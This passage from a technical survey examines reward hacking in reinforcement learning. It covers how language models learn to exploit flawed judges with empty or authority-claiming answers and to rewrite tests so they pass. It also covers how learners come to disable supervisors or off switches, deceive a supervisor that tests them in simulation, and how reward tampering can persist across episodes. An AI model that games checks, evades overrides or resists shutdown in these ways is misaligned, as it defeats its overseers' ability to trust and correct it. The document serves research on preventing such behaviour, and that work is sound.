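When language-model training compares several answers to the same question, the method is often group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It measures each answer's reward $r_i$ against the mean reward of the group, $\bar r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result $A_i$, called the advantage, replaces the return in the policy-gradient update, so answers that score below the mean become less probable.

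Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard problem. Seven are wrong and score 0, and one tricks the checker and scores 1. The mean is 0.125 and the population standard deviation is 0.331, so the exploit has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer has one of −0.38. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root, gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

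Now suppose the problem is easy, so that six honest answers score 1, the exploit scores 1 and one answer scores 0. The exploit's advantage is +0.38, the same as for each of the six honest answers. Its advantage is therefore seven times as large on the hard problem as on the easy one. In general, if a share $q$ of the group scores 1 and the rest score 0, each answer that scores 1 has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$.

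If every answer in a group scores the same, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For answers that each succeed with probability $p$, a group of size $G$ is silent in this way with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates from published training statistics that 44% of groups of eight attempts are silent, meaning that every attempt in the group gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from it. If a model can't solve a problem honestly and finds an exploit with probability 0.001 per attempt, 99.2% of its groups on that problem are silent. The model can learn only the exploit from the rest.

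With 64 answers per group instead of eight, the chance that a particular group contains this exploit rises from 0.8% to 6.2%. If the total number of answers stays fixed, however, there are fewer groups, and the expected number of exploits doesn't change. Each exploit is reinforced more strongly, because a lone success among 64 answers has an advantage of +7.94 instead of +2.65. Almost all of this increase comes from dividing by $\sigma_r$. Without that division, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO, the advantage would rise only from 0.875 to 0.984. The same paper's algebra also explains why small groups underweight rare successes. About ten answers come close to the gradient of a very large group when half of the answers succeed, but it takes about 70 when only 5% do.

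A rare answer with a high advantage doesn't necessarily become common. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) ranked correct solutions to each problem by their probability under the starting model and found that GRPO mostly raised the probability of solutions that were already likely, and almost never raised that of the least likely ones. *F-GRPO* (2026) tested a variant intended to preserve rare solutions, also with groups of eight. For 89 of 97 prompts, a set of rare correct solutions had a higher total probability after training with the variant than with ordinary GRPO.

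Both results concern correct solutions to problems that have many of them. The common solutions receive most of the rewards, and as they become more probable, the rare ones become less probable. A rare exploit could disappear in the same way on an easy prompt, but on a hard prompt there may be no other responses earning reward. An exploit that is a short fixed phrase is also probably easier to reinforce than a rare proof, because every success reinforces the same few words, whereas two long derivations of the same answer share much less text.

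### Which exploit a language model learns first

These calculations suggest that how likely a model is to learn an exploit depends on how often the model produces it and how often it is rewarded. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to solve maths problems. The only reward came from a judge, a second language model that compared each answer with a reference solution. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematics in them, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a statement that the answer is correct.

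Lyu and colleagues collected 14 kinds of empty answer. Before training, they measured how often the model wrote each kind and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying the two rates by the 256 answers in each training step gives the expected number of rewards per step, which they call exposure.

The untouched model wrote these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers. Even if a judge accepted every one, they would earn fewer than 0.03 rewards per step. Three runs from models without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on a set of its own correct answers in which each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares between runs so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how often the judge accepted it.

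In 12 of the 33 main runs with planted patterns, the model learned to exploit the judge. In all 12, the first pattern to take off was the one with the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of them, and the pattern the model wrote most often in only two. No pattern with exposure below 1.92 took off in these runs. Above that level, the time to onset fell almost in proportion as exposure rose. The patterns that took off had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before onset.

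In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns at a time, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and chose each pair so that the two rates favoured different patterns. The pattern with the higher exposure won every time. Two of those runs, with the same judge, look like this:

| Run | Pattern | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Rewards per step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
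| A | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Took off first, step 60 |
| A | "Correct", with an empty explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Did not take off |
| B | "Correct", with an empty explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Took off first, step 60 |
| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Did not take off |

In run A, the judge accepted the empty explanation more often than its rival, but the rival still prevailed. The empty explanation prevailed in run B, even though the model wrote it less often.

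An audit of the judge alone can therefore mislead. In the study, a fine-tuned version of one judge was more accurate than the original on the model's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, models trained against the fine-tuned judge exploited it in all three runs, while those trained against the original exploited it in one.

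Problem difficulty also mattered. Exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting model solved once or twice in eight attempts, but never on easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, seven had exploitation on the hard problems and none had it on the easy ones. Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7% of the empty answers in both settings, but each accepted empty answer received about 2.6 times the advantage on the hard problems, as expected from how advantages are calculated within groups. The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, which could explain part of the difference in exploitation.

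An exploit also has to earn more reward than what the model already does. In one run, the judge accepted the fake system message 30% of the time, but it accepted the model's starting answers 26% of the time. The message had the highest exposure of the available patterns, yet it stayed rare and the model learned another pattern instead. Replacing the acceptance rate in the exposure formula with the expected advantage accounts for the reward the model already gets. The corrected score was slightly better than exposure at separating the patterns that became common from the rest.

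The starting rates predict which exploit spreads first, but not always which one remains at the end of training. Once one pattern fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can displace it. In one run, "{" began to spread rapidly at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50. The judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time and "{" 69% of the time, and "Thought process:" had replaced "{" by the end of training.

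This is the best direct evidence that sampling rates cause one exploit to emerge rather than another, because the researchers set those rates themselves. But it is limited to one small model, maths problems with integer answers, and patterns the researchers already knew about. In the main runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples contained planted strings, far more than in an ordinary training set.

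*SimHack* (2026) reports similar results for programming tasks, without an audit to identify the exploit first. It fits a simulator to a few reference training runs and then predicts the step at which at least half of the answers in a new run will contain reward hacking. The median error was 11.3%. The predictions remained reasonably accurate for model sizes, learning rates and numbers of sampled answers that were not in the reference runs. The initial frequency of hacking was informative, but so were the dynamics of training, which is consistent with the takeovers that Lyu and colleagues observed.

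### Exploits that accompany good answers

A flawed judge can also reward a feature that appears in good and bad answers alike. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built such flaws on purpose in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and health questions. One judge scored each answer against a list of criteria, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, a particular format, a blessing or self-praise.

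Because the researchers knew the score without the bonus, they could identify when the score with the bonus began to diverge from it. In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the model learned to collect the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following task and the format in the health task. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced these too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them.

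Across the six runs, when a feature took off was related to whether it tended to accompany good answers in the first 60 steps. This was measured with an odds ratio, which is 1 if the feature is equally likely in good and bad answers and lower if it is more common in bad ones. Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57 on the two tasks and took off last, at steps 478 and 460. Blessings in health answers had a ratio of 1.02 and took off at step 68. A plausible reason is that as the model learns to give more good answers, the features found in them also become more common. Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations, such as how often each feature appeared at the start.

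The speed at which features spread after discovery varied much less, except for the format. When Wang and colleagues asked the starting model to include each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time with the words, blessings and self-praise but only 66% of the time with the format. A larger bonus did not make up for this difficulty. During training, the format's share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

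### What the model learned before reinforcement learning

Experiments with planted patterns don't show how a model acquires an exploit that nobody planted. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied one way this can happen, through training on another model's output. In their task, the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test that checks the solution, and it can edit both. The observed reward is 1 if the test passes, while the true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle.

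This design is based on the kind of test tampering that Baker and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues, and METR reported in 2025 in larger coding environments. Establishing whether the model did the task takes a lot of work in those environments, but here it takes only a few lines of code.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six improved at the puzzle, even though cheating would have earned the same reward. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. As is common, they had kept only the solutions that passed the test. But o4-mini had cheated on some puzzles it couldn't solve, and those solutions passed too, so about 1.2% of the fine-tuning data showed successful cheating.

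The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but several began to within 100 steps. Two of the larger ones, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

Fine-tuning on thousands of solutions could change a model in ways unrelated to the cheating, so Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions that differed only in the share that cheated (5%, 10% or 20%). The models trained with the 5% share began cheating latest. Llama-3.2-3B ended at a cheating rate of about 80% with all three shares, while Qwen2.5-3B ended at about 19% with the lowest share and roughly half with the higher ones. The share therefore affected when cheating began and, in some models, also how common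 it became.

Earlier training also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the test so that it passed automatically. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, left the test intact and changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Both kinds of tampering earn the same observed reward, so the difference suggests that reinforcement learning amplified whichever exploit each model could already produce.

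Comparisons of finished models are harder to interpret. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model with additional reinforcement learning, on tasks that involve running code and editing files. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, V3 exploited the tasks at a rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero at a rate of 13.9%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* calls this strong evidence of an association between reinforcement learning and reward hacking, while *EvalSafetyGap* calls it suggestive. The survey's wording seems fairer for a single pair of models. The comparison also can't show whether reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero new exploits or made it more likely to use ones that both models were capable of.

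### Whether the trained agent aims at reward

An agent that gets more reward by learning an exploit doesn't necessarily have reward as its goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that such an agent usually won't be a "reward optimizer", which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He later limited the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE.

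His argument starts from the fact that updates make rewarded actions more probable in similar situations. The policy doesn't have to represent or pursue reward for this to happen. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the computations that led to this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it has no reinforced habit of seeking button presses. It may even have a reason to avoid them. If it has come to care about tidying, it would predict that pressing the button itself would train it to press the button instead of tidying.

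One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training that favours reward also favours reaching red objects. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but most people don't treat fitness as their main aim.

Turner argues that the theorems guaranteeing convergence to a reward-maximising policy don't apply to practical agents. If taking a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, value iteration, a planning algorithm that repeatedly updates every state from its neighbours, would eventually send the agent there. But a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so practical agents don't explore in the way the theorems require.

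Whether an exploit is reinforced therefore depends on whether the agent's sampled episodes include it. Turner considers an agent that presses the reward button by chance early in training, and he doesn't deny that the update would make it press again. He advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can predict the consequences of pressing it. In the same way, the machine in the sensor example covers the sensor at random, receives a reward of 5 and does it again, without any concept of reward. Turner's argument is about what a trained agent cares about, and it gives designers no reason to expect that agents will leave exploits alone.

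In a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner distinguishes finding an unintended solution from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. He says language models are doing the first when they write a test's expected outputs into their code. One reader replied that the distinction makes little practical difference unless an AI can overwrite the reward itself. Another pointed to a model that was told to minimise a program's running time and overwrote the timer, a case that is hard to classify as either.

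Critics of the original essay also object that restricting it to model-free training doesn't limit what the training can produce. For example, suppose only the left of two levers gives reward. A network with no memory, trained by REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right. A second network has memory, receives a record of its past rewards, and is trained through many such switches. After another switch, it pulls the unrewarded lever a few times and then changes to the other, with no further update to its parameters. Both networks were trained with a model-free method, but the second learned to follow the reward when it moves, and a richer network might learn to plan. Some critics therefore prefer to distinguish what the training algorithm optimises from what the trained policy does.

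Current language models show something like this change of behaviour within a single context. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play a series of text games in which they could cheat, and kept a record of the earlier games in their context. Three of the five models tested cheated. They often played several games before first cheating, and were considerably more likely to cheat after that. Their parameters didn't change between games. But a model could repeat a successful trick simply because it appears in the record, so the result doesn't establish that these models were pursuing reward.

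Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had thought that reward-seeking would come too late to become an agent's main motive, because a new agent doesn't know what reward is. Language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so they may reason about how to get it, and the updates can reinforce that reasoning. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning.

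Turner's readers disagree about whether a model would ever discover that it can change the reward directly. One thinks this would be very difficult in a professional training system. Another finds it quite plausible and compares it to people trying drugs. Turner cites as evidence a 2024 Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which led a model through increasingly serious forms of gaming and then gave it access to its own reward function. By his count, the model modified the function in 8 of 33,000 trials.

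He reads this as support for his view, and it does support it as a description of the model's habits. The sampling rate is less reassuring, because a run the size of the ones Lyu and colleagues used, with 76,800 answers, would contain about 19 such attempts. Even if all of them succeeded, they would earn about 0.06 rewards per step, roughly a thirtieth of the lowest exposure at which any pattern spread in that study's main runs. Nobody has tested whether that threshold holds for larger models, longer runs or tampering with the reward function.

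## What each update rule assumes about later actions and episodes

Two agents with different update rules can train on the same episodes and learn to prefer different actions. The value of an early action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so every update rule assumes something about how the agent will choose its later actions. Most rules also assume that one episode does not affect the next. The first assumption fails when a person or a safety filter overrides the agent, and the second fails when the effects of tampering last beyond the episode. When either assumption fails, the exploits an agent learns depend partly on its update rule.

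### Interrupting an agent while it learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so the robot gets no reward for the trip. Going outside therefore yields 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort. Its reward function is correct, but the interruptions have changed the task it is learning. The robot would also have a reason to disable its shutdown button if it could.

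Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to make the interruption act on the robot's policy instead of its surroundings. When someone presses the button, the robot temporarily follows a different policy, such as driving back indoors, as though it had chosen to. They call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy still converges to the one that would be best if it were never interrupted again. Interruptions must leave some room for exploration, so the proofs allow the probability of interruption to approach 1 only gradually.

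Q-learning has this property because its target uses the highest estimate in the next state, whatever the agent ends up doing there. Sarsa's target uses the action that actually comes next, which may be the supervisor's, so Sarsa lacks the property. In the paper's counterexample, with a discount factor of 0.5, one route is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 if interruptions occur at least half the time in its second state. Another route avoids that state and is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to take that route and thereby avoids the interruptions.

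A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. In "Safe Sarsa", the learner draws the next action in its target from its own policy, even if the supervisor executed a different action. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised planning agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, so the property isn't limited to model-free learning. They left open whether policy-search methods can be made safely interruptible.

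### The on-policy explanation

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the prediction with neural networks. In one small world, the agent walks through a corridor to a goal that gives a reward of 50. One square has a 50% chance of triggering an interruption that holds the agent in place until the episode ends, with a penalty of 1 per step. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour to press a button. A performance score hidden from the agent counts only uninterrupted episodes, so pressing the button raises observed reward and lowers the score.

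A2C, an on-policy method that combines policy gradients with learned values, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored it. For this result, Leike and colleagues had to code Rainbow to learn from the action that the interruption executed, "up", instead of the action the agent had proposed, "left".

In a second world, ignoring such changes is a mistake. A flask of whisky on the way to the goal gives a reward of 5, but after drinking it the agent acts at random 90% of the time and has trouble reaching the goal. Rainbow drank the whisky, while the same network with a Sarsa update learned to walk around it.

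Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to off-policy and on-policy learning. An off-policy learner works out the best policy assuming it can follow that policy, and the best policy after the whisky is still to walk straight to the gold. An on-policy learner takes its own unsteady behaviour into account. The explanation fits all the agents they ran, but Safe Sarsa was already hard to reconcile with it, because that rule evaluates the agent's current policy yet ignores interruptions.

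### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a more general account. They add one element to an ordinary Markov decision process:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

A modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) adds to a Markov decision process the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without overrides, this probability equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. It can depend on the whole policy as well as on the agent's choice in the current state, so the model covers a supervisor who simulates the agent elsewhere, or inspects its network, before letting it act. The model also covers worn motors and physical damage.

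The usual objectives of reinforcement learning all lead to an optimal policy in an ordinary decision process, but in a MAMDP they can lead to different policies. Policy search tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest returns. One example is evolution strategies, which repeatedly vary a policy's parameters and favour the better variants. The returns include the effects of every override, so the policy with the highest return is the one that does best with the supervisor present.

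Q-learning looks for estimates that satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$P_A$ does not appear in this equation, so the equation and its solution are the same as for the problem without a supervisor. As long as the overrides don't prevent full exploration, tabular Q-learning converges to that solution, and the agent acts as if nobody could override it.

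For Sarsa, the maximum gives way to an average over the next action:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} w(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a')$$

The weights $w$ can be the agent's own policy $\pi$ or the distribution of executed actions, $P_A$. In an ordinary decision process, there is no reason to distinguish them. Langlois and Everitt call the version that uses $\pi$ Virtual Sarsa, and it converges to the same values as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed actions, so its estimates include later overrides. But it still picks the action that would be best *if executed*, ignoring the chance that the supervisor will override the current action.

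To compare them, give the machine with the sensor a supervisor who replaces Cover with Leave nine times out of ten. Add a third option at the start, which is to switch the supervisor off for the rest of the episode, at a cost of 0.5, and then go to the sensor. Once exploration has died away, the learners value the options like this:

| Learner | Work | Approach | Switch off, then approach | Choice |
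|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 5 | 4.5 | Approach |
| Virtual Sarsa | 1 | 5 | 4.5 | Approach |
| Empirical Sarsa | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Switch off |
| Policy search | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Switch off |

Cover yields a reward of 5 on the rare occasions when it succeeds, so Q-learning estimates the value of both Cover and Approach at 5. The agent keeps going to the sensor and averages a reward of 0.5, half of what Work would yield. By its estimates, it would gain nothing by giving up reward to disable the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa and policy search value Approach at the reward it actually earns. Both would settle on Work if they couldn't disable the supervisor, so supervision would have led them to do the task. Because they can disable it, they do so and then cover the sensor.

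Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways of getting around an override. An agent can bring about states where overrides are less restrictive, for instance by disabling an off switch or hiding. It can also adopt a policy that doesn't trigger the override, for instance by looking harmless to an inspector. Policy search gives an agent an incentive to do both, Empirical Sarsa only the first, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa neither.

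Empirical Sarsa may also have no policy to converge to. In one counterexample, an action has the highest estimate unless the policy chooses it with probability 1. If the policy does, the override replaces the action with a bad one, so its value drops to −0.8 and another action worth 2 becomes preferable. Therefore, no policy is greedy with respect to its own estimates.

*Discovering Agents (2022)*, which represents the MAMDP as a causal graph, points out that ignoring how the overrides work is generally suboptimal. This is true when optimality is measured by the agent's observed reward, but designers may be glad to give up some of that reward for an agent that leaves the off switch alone.

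### A supervisor who tests the agent in simulation

Langlois and Everitt built a game in which these differences directly affect reward hacking. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function gives 1 more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real one to abort, with a penalty of 3.

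All 100 training runs of each learner ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the game.

| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

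An honest agent that chose reality and completed the task everywhere would average 1.8. Q-learning estimates the value of choosing reality at 2.8 but gets −2.6, and further training does not correct the estimate. Empirical Sarsa learns that choosing reality ends badly, so it chooses the simulation, where nobody stops it. The evolution strategy finds the deceptive policy, which behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw only in reality, but it needs orders of magnitude more data.

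Q-learning is the worst of the three by observed reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider it and Virtual Sarsa arguably the most preferable, because both algorithms exploit the flaw openly and the supervisor can see that the reward function is wrong. This seems right if the supervisor reliably catches the attempts, but if the supervisor missed some, the agents would keep making them.

The four learners also behaved as predicted in simplified versions of the off-switch and whisky worlds. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Neither pair got both worlds right, because each learner either takes overrides into account in both or ignores them in both.

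A learner's behavior depends on whether the quantity it converges to includes the overrides. These results rule out being on-policy as a general explanation. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, and empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy are both on-policy but behave differently in the simulation game.

Designers can also change that quantity without changing the algorithm. If Q-learning records the action the agent chose instead of the one executed, some overrides become part of how the environment responds to the agent's actions, and the agent learns to allow for them. *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap (2022)* deliberately makes a similar choice. Its driving agent learns with TD3, an off-policy method, under a supervisor that takes over before a crash. Each intervention ends the episode with a penalty of 1, so the agent learns to avoid interventions. On a track,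 it can only do that by driving safely, but an agent that could reach the supervisor's controls could also do it by tampering with them.

### Where Monte Carlo learning falls

Monte Carlo control averages returns and shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest averages. Langlois and Everitt do not analyse it, so its behaviour has to be inferred. If it credits each return to the action that was executed, the average for action $a$ in state $s$ estimates the return from executing $a$ and continuing under any later overrides. Empirical Sarsa estimates the same value, so Monte Carlo control should choose "switch off" in the sensor example and go to the simulation in the game above.

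A remark by Leike and colleagues supports this. They restricted Rainbow to one-step updates because it quickly learned to avoid the whisky with three-step returns. A three-step return combines three rewards the agent received with an estimate of the later rewards. A full Monte Carlo return contains only received rewards, so it should include the full effect of the random stumbling after the whisky.

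If the learner credits returns to intended actions instead, its estimates also account for overrides of the current action, and the estimate for Cover drops from 5 to 0.5. Even then, it probably wouldn't learn to deceive the supervisor in the simulation game. Exploiting the flaw in simulation reduces the agent's reward only in *other* episodes, when it acts in reality. The average for exploiting in simulation never includes that reduction, so its estimate stays at 1, compared with 0 for completing the task. Policy search finds the deception because it scores each policy on both kinds of episode together.

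Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving interrupted episodes out of the average, an obvious fix, is likely to introduce its own bias. If a supervisor interrupts a robot only when it is about to fall down the stairs, deleting those episodes removes most of the evidence that the stairs are dangerous.

Later overrides affect REINFORCE's updates through the return $G_t$, as they do in Monte Carlo control. But the update formula gives the gradient of the expected return only if the policy itself chose the action $a_t$. When a supervisor chose the action, the update still treats it as the policy's choice. Langlois and Everitt tested this with three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and an override that favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst action and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa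 always chose the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE divided its choices almost evenly between the best and the middle action and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left a full explanation of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

### Overrides in recent systems

Safety filters are a common form of override. Langlois and Everitt cite a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a learned filter blocked dangerous actions, but the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled it.

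Work from 2026 extends the mathematics to longer interventions. *Q-OIL (2026)* studies robots that learn from people who sometimes take over, and describes the executed policy as a mixture of the human's and the learner's, with weights that depend on recent history. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides (2026)* applies the MAMDP to drones and adds a probability that each supervisor hands control back after a given number of steps. In both, the chance of an override depends on more than the current state, whereas $P_A$ uses only the state and the policy. A learner that sees only the current state may be unable to tell whether an intervention is under way.

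For language models, the consequences depend on how the training system records a blocked action. Suppose a model writes a command, a filter blocks it, and the episode continues. If the record keeps the command as the model wrote it, the block is part of the environment's response and lowers the final reward. Policy-gradient training would then favour outputs that don't trigger the filter, whether they are harmless or only look harmless. This is an inference from the update rule and assumes that the model samples both kinds of output.

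*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor (2026)* cites a study by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish which found, according to its title, that incomplete tasks "induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs". This resistance may come from a history of overrides in training, but it could also arise because a model has learned to finish tasks and a shutdown would stop it from doing so. The MAMDP results don't distinguish between these explanations.

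### Learners that change their own future data

The theory so far lets the agent influence what happens within an episode but assumes that each new episode starts from the same distribution. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that break this assumption through auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning its readers' tastes or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) distinguishes this shift from goal misgeneralisation, where a trained system behaves badly in a new setting that it did not cause.

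Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as though it didn't. A learner that considers only immediate reward ($\gamma = 0$) should have no reason to invest in its future inputs. They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action, which it cannot observe:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
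|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the next step's reward by 1. The designers want a short-sighted agent, so an agent passes the test only by defecting. Plain REINFORCE with $\gamma = 0$ almost always passed.

Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ failed in 10 of 30 runs, cooperating most of the time. In these runs the estimates for both actions stayed near −0.07. Given the rewards in the table, an estimate of −0.07 for cooperating means that about 93% of cooperative moves followed another cooperative move, while the same estimate for defecting means that only about 43% of defections followed a cooperative move. These percentages differ because the agent tends to repeat its previous action. Whenever the estimate for defecting becomes the higher one, the agent defects several times in a row, receives −0.5 for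 most of those moves, and the estimate falls again. The pattern persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

To produce this failure, Krueger and colleagues started the agent after a cooperative move and gave it one artificial memory of a defection that earned a reward of −0.5. Without a start of this kind, Q-learning always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how often the guarantee fails in practice.

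Meta-learning, in which an outer procedure adjusts the learners themselves, caused failures more readily. The experiments used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations with frequent replacement often learned to cooperate, although every learner still had $\gamma = 0$. One cause is that the outer loop selects over a longer period than the inner learner considers. Another is that a learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated on the previous step too, and so scores well when the outer loop compares learners. When REINFORCE on the summed rewards of each interval replaced this outer loop, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step, which is consistent with the first explanation.

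The proposed mitigation, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next and gains no advantage over it. Swapping reduced cooperation to near the level seen without meta-learning, although small populations with replacement at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, every Q-learning run passed the test.

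In a simulated news service, articles changed readers' interests and determined which readers came back. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, and both the readership and its interests changed faster. Above 60% accuracy, it also caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Context swapping made no significant difference to this. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuited to the task because the copies of the service become less alike over time, so the best recommendation in one is no longer the best in another. Because the simulation was designed to make readers change, it shows how meta-learning can amplify such change but does not estimate how large the change would be on a real platform.

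### Tampering that survives a reset

The same reasoning applies to a reward channel that stays altered after an episode ends. This is an inference, worked out on a variant of the sensor example. Suppose fitting the cover takes a whole episode and earns a reward of 0. The cover then stays on for the next ten episodes, and the reward in each is 5 whatever the machine does. Fitting the cover again restarts the ten episodes. The machine can't detect whether the cover is on.

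Over 11 episodes, covering once yields a total reward of 50, while working throughout yields 11. But a Monte Carlo return stops at the end of its episode, and Q-learning doesn't bootstrap past a terminal state, so neither method credits any of the 50 to covering. Both credit the rewards of 5 to the machine's actions in the later episodes, which are mostly Work. The tampering therefore inflates the estimated value of honest work, and the estimates don't reflect the incentive to tamper.

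It may not stay hidden for long. Suppose the machine has worked 20 times for a reward of 1 and then covers the sensor once by chance, for a reward of 0. If it tries Cover again during the next ten episodes, it earns 5, and the average for Cover rises to 2.5. The average for Work is then at most 65/29, or about 2.24. Cover now has the higher average, so the machine keeps choosing it, which renews the cover and keeps the reward at 5. If the machine tries Cover at random in 5% of episodes, its chance of doing so within those ten episodes is 40%. As in the prisoner's dilemma, no reward is carried from one episode to another. The averages differ because they come from different mixtures of covered and uncovered episodes.

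An outer loop can find the exploit without this coincidence. If it compares learners by total observed reward over 11 episodes, it copies the one that tampers, which has a total of 50, compared with 11 for the one that doesn't. A development team makes the same selection by hand when it trains several times and keeps the run with the highest observed reward.

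## Optimising a learned reward model from samples

For many tasks, nobody can write a reward function or build a sensor that recognises success, but people can compare two attempts and pick the better one. Designers therefore train a reward model, a neural network that predicts these judgements, and use its score as the observed reward. Any output that the network scores too highly is a possible exploit.

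### Training on comparisons

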